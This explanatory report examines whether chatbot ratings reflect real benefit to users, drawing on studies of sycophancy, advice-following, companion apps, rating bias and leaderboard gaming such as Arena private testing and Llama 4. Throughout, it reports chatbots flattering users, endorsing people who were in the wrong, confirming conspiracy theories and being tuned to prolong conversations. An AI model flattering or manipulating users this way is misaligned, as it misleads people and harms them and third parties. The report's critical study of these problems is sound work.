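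On 31 August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online service, the first chatbot in that category, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with additional rules. Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* explains that these rules require OpenAI to identify and reduce risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing.

Reputation matters to investors as well as users. In UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, Friar says that investors ask first about trust and then about how OpenAI will make money from its consumer audience. As a finance chief raising money, Friar has an obvious interest in saying this, but a scandal over flattery would still be expensive for a company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

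Business customers may be the strongest restraint on flattery, because a firm that pays for software or financial analysis will usually notice when the work is wrong, and praise won't persuade it to renew. These customers provided about 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, when it was turning towards companies and programmers, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. The investor-research site Sacra now puts their share above half.

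### Do other business models produce less flattery?

Anthropic has refused to put ads in its chatbot, Claude, yet it earned $11.6 billion in the June quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. A developer can therefore succeed without advertising, but this doesn't show that going without ads makes a chatbot more candid. Anthropic developed its sycophancy test before Claude was on public sale, which suggests that its research interests mattered more than its source of income. Researchers also told the Wall Street Journal that sycophancy still affects all chatbots to some extent.

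Companies that charge users may also try to keep them talking. Chai sold subscriptions but still chose replies that lengthened conversations. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, made money more directly from users' attachment. It used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and when it began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to keep supplying the app, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the New York Times that the company had foreseen risks in training chatbots to keep people coming back.

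Replika sold companionship, so users' dependence could increase its sales. Someone who pays for an assistant to write software has much less reason to reward flattery, because they can see whether the program works. A company's incentive to flatter probably depends more on what customers are buying, and how soon they can tell whether they got it, than on whether the money comes from ads or subscriptions. ChatGPT serves both people who want companionship and people who want working software, often with the same model.

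## Do users who give high ratings benefit?

A person who wants advice or company, unlike one who wants working software, often can't tell whether a conversation did them good by the time the app asks for a rating. Researchers have tested in several ways whether approval and heavy use go with benefit in such cases, and the answer depends a great deal on what people use the assistant for. In one set of experiments, the replies that people rated higher also left them less willing to mend a quarrel.

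### What would make a satisfaction score valid?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and compare with a test score. Researchers instead work out what should be true if the score measures the quality, then check whether it is. The result depends on what someone claims the score shows, so a thumbs-up may be a good measure of whether an answer pleased the user but a bad measure of whether it helped.

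If a company treats satisfaction as a sign of benefit, the score should agree with other evidence of benefit, such as a finished task. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a score should also be unrelated to things it isn't meant to measure. For example, ratings of advice shouldn't rise because the app has a nicer typeface. The score should also predict how users fare later and mean the same thing in different groups. If one group gives five stars for useful help and another gives them out of politeness, comparing their averages is a poor way to find out which group gained more.

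Benefit also needs a definition, and wellbeing researchers use several. Momentary feeling is how good or bad someone feels right now. Life satisfaction is how someone judges their life as a whole. Flourishing is broader and includes purpose, close relationships and a sense of belonging. Frank criticism of a business plan may spoil someone's afternoon, leave their life satisfaction unchanged, and save them from a debt that would have strained their marriage. A thumbs-up given seconds after a reply most closely reflects momentary feeling.

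### Higher ratings for flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time.

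In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either an endorsing or a critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

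| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Since assignment was random, the replies caused both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by ratings would pick the one that made users less likely to apologise. That chatbot would probably also do better on engagement, since participants said they were about 13% more likely to come back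 to it.

The forum's verdict is some reason to think that people in the imagined conflicts should have apologised. Nobody judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm, although the researchers accepted only conflicts similar to one of four examples. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions soon after the conversation, so they can't tell whether any friendship ended.

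In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply, although AI had written all of them. This label alone raised the rated quality by 0.64 points, about 70% as much as endorsement did, but had no detectable effect on how far the reply changed people's view of the conflict. The ratings failed Campbell and Fiske's test here because the label raised them without changing the advice or detectably changing its influence.

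Ratings also leave out the other party to the quarrel, who may have lost an apology but doesn't get to rate the conversation.

### Do people gain from the advice they follow?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for two to three weeks after each had talked to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes. Most of the researchers were at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, under instructions that varied how cautious, practical and personal the advice was. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

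At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed it. But following the advice brought no extra wellbeing. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a measure combining ten questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

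Random assignment makes this good evidence that one conversation with GPT‑4o about a problem does no more for general wellbeing than one about hobbies. It is weaker evidence that the advice was useless. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't compare either kind of conversation with no conversation. Opposite changes, such as lower mood and higher satisfaction with life, can also cancel out in a combined score. Some good advice doesn't make people happier. A person who has a suspicious mole checked may be much better off but feel no different, or feel worse for a while.

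The trial also compares two kinds of rating. Right after the chat, participants rated the advice on several qualities, including its value to them. This value rating did not help predict whether they followed the advice once the researchers accounted for their stated intention to follow it. At the follow-up, participants said whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their wellbeing had also improved more. The later rating therefore agreed with the wellbeing measure, but both were self-reports, and a cheerful or highly motivated person may follow more advice and give better answers to every question.

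Luettgau and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, but a flattering reply can come with plausible ones.

Luettgau and colleagues also found a small benefit from personalisation. When GPT‑4o had details about the participant, advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than without the details, but no higher than in the hobby group. Information about users can evidently make advice more useful, although the models trained by Williams and colleagues used it to single out victims.

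### A month of daily use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

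Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot. The link was clearer for emotional dependence (regression coefficient 0.10) than for loneliness (0.03). But participants chose how long to talk, so these figures don't show that using ChatGPT less would have made anyone less lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

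The random assignment to text or voice is more informative. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Yet among people with the same daily use, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, which suggests that more engagement does not always mean more harm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, also reports that people who began with high dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text.

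The voices made people talk longer. If some users came to depend on ChatGPT because the voice kept them talking, comparing people with the same daily use leaves out that part of the harm. The benefits of voice also faded among people who used it for longer each day. A company deciding whether to offer a voice needs to know its total effect, including any effect of the extra minutes.

Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

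### What surveys of companion users can show

The trial assigned people a daily task, whereas people choose to use AI companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The survey's wellbeing score is closer to a measure of flourishing than of mood, because it averages answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

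People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.27. People who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing (−0.48). The two results combine in a way that matters for engagement metrics. In a model that lets the link with intensity differ between groups, its coefficient is 0.30 for people with other main uses. For companionship users it is lower by 0.31:

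$$0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01$$

So more intensive use went with higher wellbeing in one group but not in the other. An engagement score that treats both groups alike would therefore not mean the same thing for each. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because it did not appear when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots or from the chat logs that 237 people donated.

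"Intensity" also has an unusual meaning here, because only two of the seven questions are about behaviour, such as time spent per day. The other five are about emotional connection and daily routine, so the score partly measures how much people like their chatbots. People who feel good about life may also like their chatbots.

A survey taken at one time can't show whether AI companions make people unhappy or whether people seek them out because they are already unhappy. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests in its headline that companions cause the harm, but the data fit the other explanation just as well.

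A second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them (odds ratio 1.95). But intensity at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and current use.

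Zhang and colleagues report an indirect link between heavy chatbot use and lower wellbeing. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily later, later heavy users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. The links are tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of early use. Later use, time with others and later wellbeing were also measured in the same survey, so the same pattern could appear if people who became depressed during the year withdrew from friends and talked to a chatbot instead. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and those who fared unusually well or badly may be among them.

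### Who rates, and when?

Meta AI's users rarely left hearts, but the share of people who give a rating depends on how an app asks. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 30,000 conversations with an assistant for cooking and home repairs on Amazon's Alexa. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users rated 16.7% of conversations.

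The Alexa ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which suggests that people mostly responded when they felt strongly. If respondents were a random sample of users, a low response rate would matter little, because a thousand of them would be enough to estimate the share who are satisfied to within about three percentage points.

Ratings can understate how many conversations go well if reasonably satisfied users rarely leave them. Suppose that of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 delight the user, 7,000 go reasonably well and 2,000 go badly. If 10% of delighted users, 0.5% of reasonably satisfied users and 5% of disappointed users leave a rating, the company receives 135 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. It would conclude that 57% of conversations went well, when 80% did. A randomised A/B test cancels this error only if people are equally likely to rate both versions, and ending one version with a warm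 goodbye may change how likely they are to rate it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average.

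Where the researchers found signs that the harm had actually occurred, approval depended on the type of harm. It was still above average among users who had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. But it was well below average among users who had acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had drafted for them. Many of those users expressed regret, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

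The simplest explanation is that ratings fall once people notice the harm. This is partly true by construction, because the classifiers often identified harm from the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The finding on false beliefs is more informative because those users didn't know anything was wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, so the data don't show that the distortion caused the approval, only that whatever lowers ratings of bad conversations in general was not enough to make users rate these ones badly.

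The mix of people who rate can also change over time. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so emotional conversations may make up more of the rated sample. This shift could account for part of a rise in the average rating from one year to the next.

### Would outside judges do better?

Ferreira and colleagues asked three annotators to read 100 of the Alexa conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. After sorting the ratings into positive and negative, they calculated agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement due to luck:

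$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.59, but with the users 61% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.22. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and two people guessing would agree on about half the conversations.

Ferreira and colleagues think the annotators applied stricter standards, and the annotators' average rating was lower, at 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4. But strictness can't fully explain the difference, because annotators who took a point off every conversation would still rank them in the same order as the users, and the two rankings were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.24. Users know things that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the cake they baked rose. Their moods and expectations also vary, so a single rating contains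 a lot of noise.

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, found further evidence that readers of a transcript miss part of the user's experience. They collected about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, each rated by the person who had it. A language model that read two transcripts picked the one with the higher rating 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they added measures of how the conversation unfolded, such as delays, repetition and sudden changes of topic. Longer conversations also tended to get lower ratings, so message counts and user ratings could lead companies to opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

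The three annotators' agreement shows that their judgements were consistent, but they could all have missed the same thing. For comparing two versions of an assistant, noise in users' ratings is a smaller problem than a systematic preference, such as the preference for endorsement that Cheng and colleagues measured. Averaging ratings over thousands of conversations reduces the noise but not the preference.

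### Bond and Lang's objection to averages

Most of these studies compare average answers on a scale. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that such comparisons almost never establish which group is happier, because an answer of 4 indicates more happiness than an answer of 3 but not how much more.

Suppose every user of an old assistant answers 3 on a satisfaction question. With the new one, 60% answer 4 and 40% answer 2, so the average rises to 3.2. But if the step from 2 to 3 is twice as large in real satisfaction as the step from 3 to 4, each 2 should count as 1, and the average falls to 2.8. Users would give the same answers in either case, so the answers alone can't show whether average satisfaction rose or fell.

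Statisticians often get round the unequal steps by assuming that satisfaction follows a bell curve beneath the answers. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't settle the matter unless both groups have exactly the same spread. Let one group have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first group looks happier. But if true happiness is the exponential of this quantity, which keeps everyone in the same order, a group's average becomes

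$$e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

where μ is the original average and σ the standard deviation. The first group now averages 2.0 and the second 3.1. With similar transformations, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

One reply is to compare medians. Stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so in the example with the two assistants, the median rises from 3 to 4 however large the steps between ratings are. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues developed this approach for happiness surveys. It has a serious drawback for AI assistants. The median doesn't reflect how badly the least satisfied users fare, so it wouldn't change if a model harmed 2% of its users.

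Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, for which there is little evidence. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald later found that people's single-number answers predict whether they will leave a job, a partner or a home. They also found that the likelihood of leaving changes fairly steadily along the scale, which would be surprising if the steps were very unequal.

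These replies are convincing when the difference between groups is large and their answers are similarly spread. They help less with a small gain in an A/B test, especially if the new version delights some people and annoys others. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with a method that doesn't assume equal steps between answers, although such methods normally still rely on assumptions about the spread. A company can avoid part of the problem by publishing how many users chose each answer, so that others can check whether the result depends on the spacing.

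### Where a rating is a fair proxy

Some studies have found that chatbots help people. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, adults who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, had larger improvements in depression and anxiety than people on a waiting list. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, including one by De Freitas and colleagues. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. They also preferred GPT‑4o to its successor GPT‑5 on every measure except sycophancy, so GPT‑4o appealed to experts as well as the public. But these rankings, like users' ratings, measure people's opinions of the advice rather than its effects.

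Ratings follow success when users can see whether they have succeeded. Alexa users who never started a task gave an average rating of 3.05, those who started one gave 3.84, and those who finished gave 4.17. Progress only weakly predicts an individual's rating, with a correlation of 0.26, and a pleasant assistant may itself keep people cooking. Still, a version that gets more people to the end of a recipe should earn better ratings.

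A rating is a fair proxy for benefit when users can check the result before rating it and are the main people affected. This is true of recipes, repairs, spreadsheets and most small programs. It is also true of entertainment, where enjoyment is most of the benefit, although a high rating for one evening's chat doesn't show that chatting every evening is good for the user.

A high rating is weaker evidence of benefit for factual questions, because people who ask them usually don't know the answer. Ratings alone are a poor guide to advice about quarrels, medical worries and suspicions about other people, where users may never discover a mistake and the mistake may harm someone else. Asking users for another rating after a few weeks would help with advice that has visible results, such as how to prepare for a job interview. A later rating would reveal little if the user has come to believe in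 a conspiracy and is still grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

People use the same assistant for tasks as different as finding recipes and getting relationship advice, so a single average over all conversations mixes reliable ratings with unreliable ones. A company that reported ratings separately for each kind of task would give a much clearer picture of whether its users benefit.

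## How can a developer raise its score without helping users?

A developer decides what to measure, what to count, whom to ask and when, who marks the answers, how to combine the marks (for example, into one average for recipes and relationship advice), which versions to test and which results to publish. Each of these decisions can raise the score without helping users. Most also have respectable reasons, so a choice that makes the product look good is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

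### Choosing what success means

In its August 2025 statement on what ChatGPT is for, OpenAI defined success as people doing what they came to do, but said it tracks how often they return. It also said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but gave no figure for how often users succeed.

A company can publicly define success one way and manage by a different measure without saying anything false. If someone gets a clear explanation of their lab results and has no further questions for two months, ChatGPT has succeeded by OpenAI's definition, but that person counts as a lost user in a weekly return rate. OpenAI expects that the people ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul".

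In Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association argues that companies will keep designing chatbots to hold people on the platform as long as engagement is the business model. OpenAI's own statements show that the concept it tracks differs from the one it states, but there is no evidence that it stated one to disguise the fact that it was tracking the other. The company also said that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

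### Messages, people and weeks

Suppose 0.1% of an assistant's messages are harmful. The company can truthfully report that 99.9% are safe. But if a user receives 100 messages, and each has the same independent chance of being harmful, the probability of meeting at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

If 0.1% of messages are harmful and each message carries the same independent risk, about 9.5% of users who receive 100 messages will see at least one harmful message, as will 63% of those who receive 1,000. Real harm probably clusters in certain conversations, which changes how many users see it. If all the harmful messages went to the same 1% of users who receive 100 messages, each of them would see ten and everyone else would see none, but the share of harmful messages would still be 0.1%.

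In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates in both units for three kinds of worrying conversation.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first row represents about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million, although some people belong in more than one row. The figures count users who showed these signs, not users whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In the suicide row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one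 by the other would be meaningless.

OpenAI published both columns, so readers can see the larger number. If it had published only the messages column, each problem would have looked three to seven times smaller. The length of the period also matters, because if different people show these signs in different weeks, the share over a year is higher than the share in any one week.

A developer's safety record can look better when it is measured by response rather than by conversation. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each conversation has 30 replies and failures are independent, about 26% of conversations with the newer models contain at least one failure, compared with about 99% for the earlier model. The improvement is large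 by either measure, but reporting that 99% of responses comply makes the problem seem closer to solved than reporting that about three quarters of conversations do.

Scoring the wrong unit can even reward mistakes. Arena, the public voting site, also scores AI agents on how well they respond to correction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this score at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out, so a model had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes and earned no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena changed the method in September 2026 to judge every turn it could. Two weeks later it redefined another score, for the use of computer commands, and said that many models had shifted in the ranking as a result, although the models themselves had not changed.

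### Whom to ask, and when

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. Of the 800 who keep using it, 90% are satisfied, and of the 200 who have left, 40% are. Overall satisfaction is

$$\frac{720 + 80}{1{,}000} = 80\%$$

If the company surveys only the 800 returning users, 720 of whom are satisfied, it reports 90% satisfaction. If half of the 80 dissatisfied users then leave, the score rises to about 95%, because 720 of the remaining 760 are satisfied.

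People who have left are hard to reach, so a company may end up surveying only current users without intending to. No public evidence shows that an AI company has left out lost users to raise its score. There are milder documented cases. Chai, for example, averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages and gave a sound statistical reason for doing so.

Even if no users leave, the sample can change when a new source of votes is added. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests between two models, and in May it started counting those votes. The new votes came with longer, harder questions and more coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases and warned that scores might shift slightly. Someone who controlled a ranking and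 wanted a particular model to rise could add similar votes without the correction, though nobody has reported such a case.

A developer can also raise its score by choosing when to ask for ratings. Alexa users who finished a recipe or repair gave higher ratings than those who never started, so an assistant that asked only after the last step would collect mostly the higher ratings.

A small change to a button's wording could also raise a score. OpenAI's August 2025 statement includes a picture of a reminder to take a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The button for stopping also praises the reminder. If OpenAI counted those clicks as satisfaction, it would include people who only wanted to stop chatting. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this.

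### Who marks the answers?

In an addendum to the safety documentation for GPT‑5, OpenAI calls its main measure "not_unsafe". Language models grade each reply, which passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's own policy disallows. OpenAI wrote that policy, trained the model being tested, and created new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance alongside the release that did well on them. There is an innocent explanation for the timing, since the company was only beginning to test these problems systematically and needed some test.

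The company also controls the detector that finds worrying conversations in live traffic. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake, or 1,629 in total. If engineers halve the rate of false alarms, the total falls to about 1,130. The company could then report a 31% drop in flagged users even though nobody's health had changed. OpenAI describes this problem in a footnote to its October figures and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

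In September 2026, OpenAI released a public wellbeing test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about everyday conversations on stress or relationships. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop the test. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists separately wrote criteria for a good reply to each of its 1,215 artificial conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations.

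OpenAI generated four replies from each model and used its own GPT‑5.6 Sol to grade them against the specialists' criteria. Diario TI objects that one company designed the test, picked the grader and published the results. It concludes that the scores are OpenAI's findings, not an independent clinical validation. That is fair, although the specialists' written criteria leave the grader less freedom than a general request to rate the reply would. The test is also open, so a rival can run it again with a different grader to see whether the ranking changes. If it didn't, this objection would be much weaker.

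A similar project suggests that automated grading is usable but imperfect. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had a language model judge 48,540 simulated conversations with ten assistants. In a sample that experts reviewed, the judge matched the majority of experts 83.3% of the time (kappa 0.67). If the mismatches arise because the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of reply, a developer who used the same judge during training could end up teaching its model to produce that kind of reply.

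If a company's standard is flawed, a reply can score well without helping the user, even when graders apply the standard perfectly. OpenAI's October post includes a model reply to a user who prefers chatbots to people. The reply encourages human connection, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. A writer at Platformer noted that this question invites more conversation, and a compliment, from someone who may already be too attached. OpenAI presented the reply as an example of what it trains its models to do, so its graders would presumably approve of it.

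### How much each part counts

A developer can score higher by choosing an index whose weights favor its model. For example, one assistant might do the helpful thing in 80% of tests and avoid the harmful thing in 40%, while another manages 70% on both. With equal weights, the second wins 70 to 60. If helpfulness counts for four fifths of the total, the first wins 72 to 70. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of real models also changed with the weights. The models they tested differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harm but only 15.9 in being helpful, so a developer whose model does poorly at avoiding harm has a reason to prefer an index that gives more weight to helpfulness.

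The mix of questions in a test can also weight the score, even if nobody sets weights. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in *BMJ Mental Health*, examined 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test of medical advice. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% and psychosis 0.9% (about three conversations). If every conversation counts equally, a model that failed all the suicidal crises would lose only 4.5 points from its mental health average. The article recommends publishing separate results for each area.

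Emergencies make up a much larger share of MentalHealthBench, at 28.3% of conversations, and OpenAI warns that the benchmark's mix of topics doesn't match what people discuss with ChatGPT. That mix is reasonable for a safety test, but it means the overall score doesn't estimate how well ChatGPT treats its users. There is no documented case of an AI company adjusting the weights of a published wellbeing score until its own model came first.

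### Why the best of many scores is too high

A developer can inflate its score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result, even if every version is equally good. Suppose luck raises or lowers each measured score by 10 points with equal probability. With one version, the average error is zero. With two versions, the better score is 10 points too high in three cases out of four and 10 points too low in the other, which averages to 5 points too high. With ten versions, the best score is 10 points too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

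Real errors vary more smoothly. If they are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* equally good versions has an expected score of

$$E[\text{best score}] = \text{true score} + c_N\, s$$

where *c* grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The table shows the exaggeration in points for two sizes of error.

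| Versions tested | Average exaggeration if *s* = 11 | Average exaggeration if *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 |

These errors are realistic for Arena, where most scores were above 1,000 in 2025. On its scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

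Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores privately and withdraw the models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google, but found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard.

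To test the effect, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other developers' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score in each pair would have gained several places, in the first case by chance alone.

Arena correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that a company can choose to publish only the higher score.

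The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions. In one place they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, which can't both be right. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, so the result depends on how much variety the researchers assumed. Arena put the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which matches the last row of the table with an error of 5. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually removes the exaggeration.

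Arena has the stronger argument about luck, but luck may be the smaller part of the advantage from picking the best of several versions. Suppose ten versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the error in each score is 5 points. The winner will score about 24 points above the family's average. About 2 of those points are luck, and the other 22 are a real difference that would remain however many new votes were collected. A rival that entered one typical version from an equally good family would stay 22 points behind.

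Arena sees nothing wrong with giving a developer many attempts, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. That argument would hold if votes measured benefit to users, but voters can also reward length, cheerfulness or agreement. A company with 27 attempts therefore has 27 chances to find what voters like, whether or not it helps anyone.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers can gain an advantage by training on Arena's questions. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that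 the test built from its prompts has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge instead of human voters. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor way to detect better conversation. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can double its score on a popular test without improving its model's general knowledge.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard. The announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. The Decoder (2025) reported that the version developers could download ranked 32nd once the site had tested it, and that the gaps between models were often marginal.

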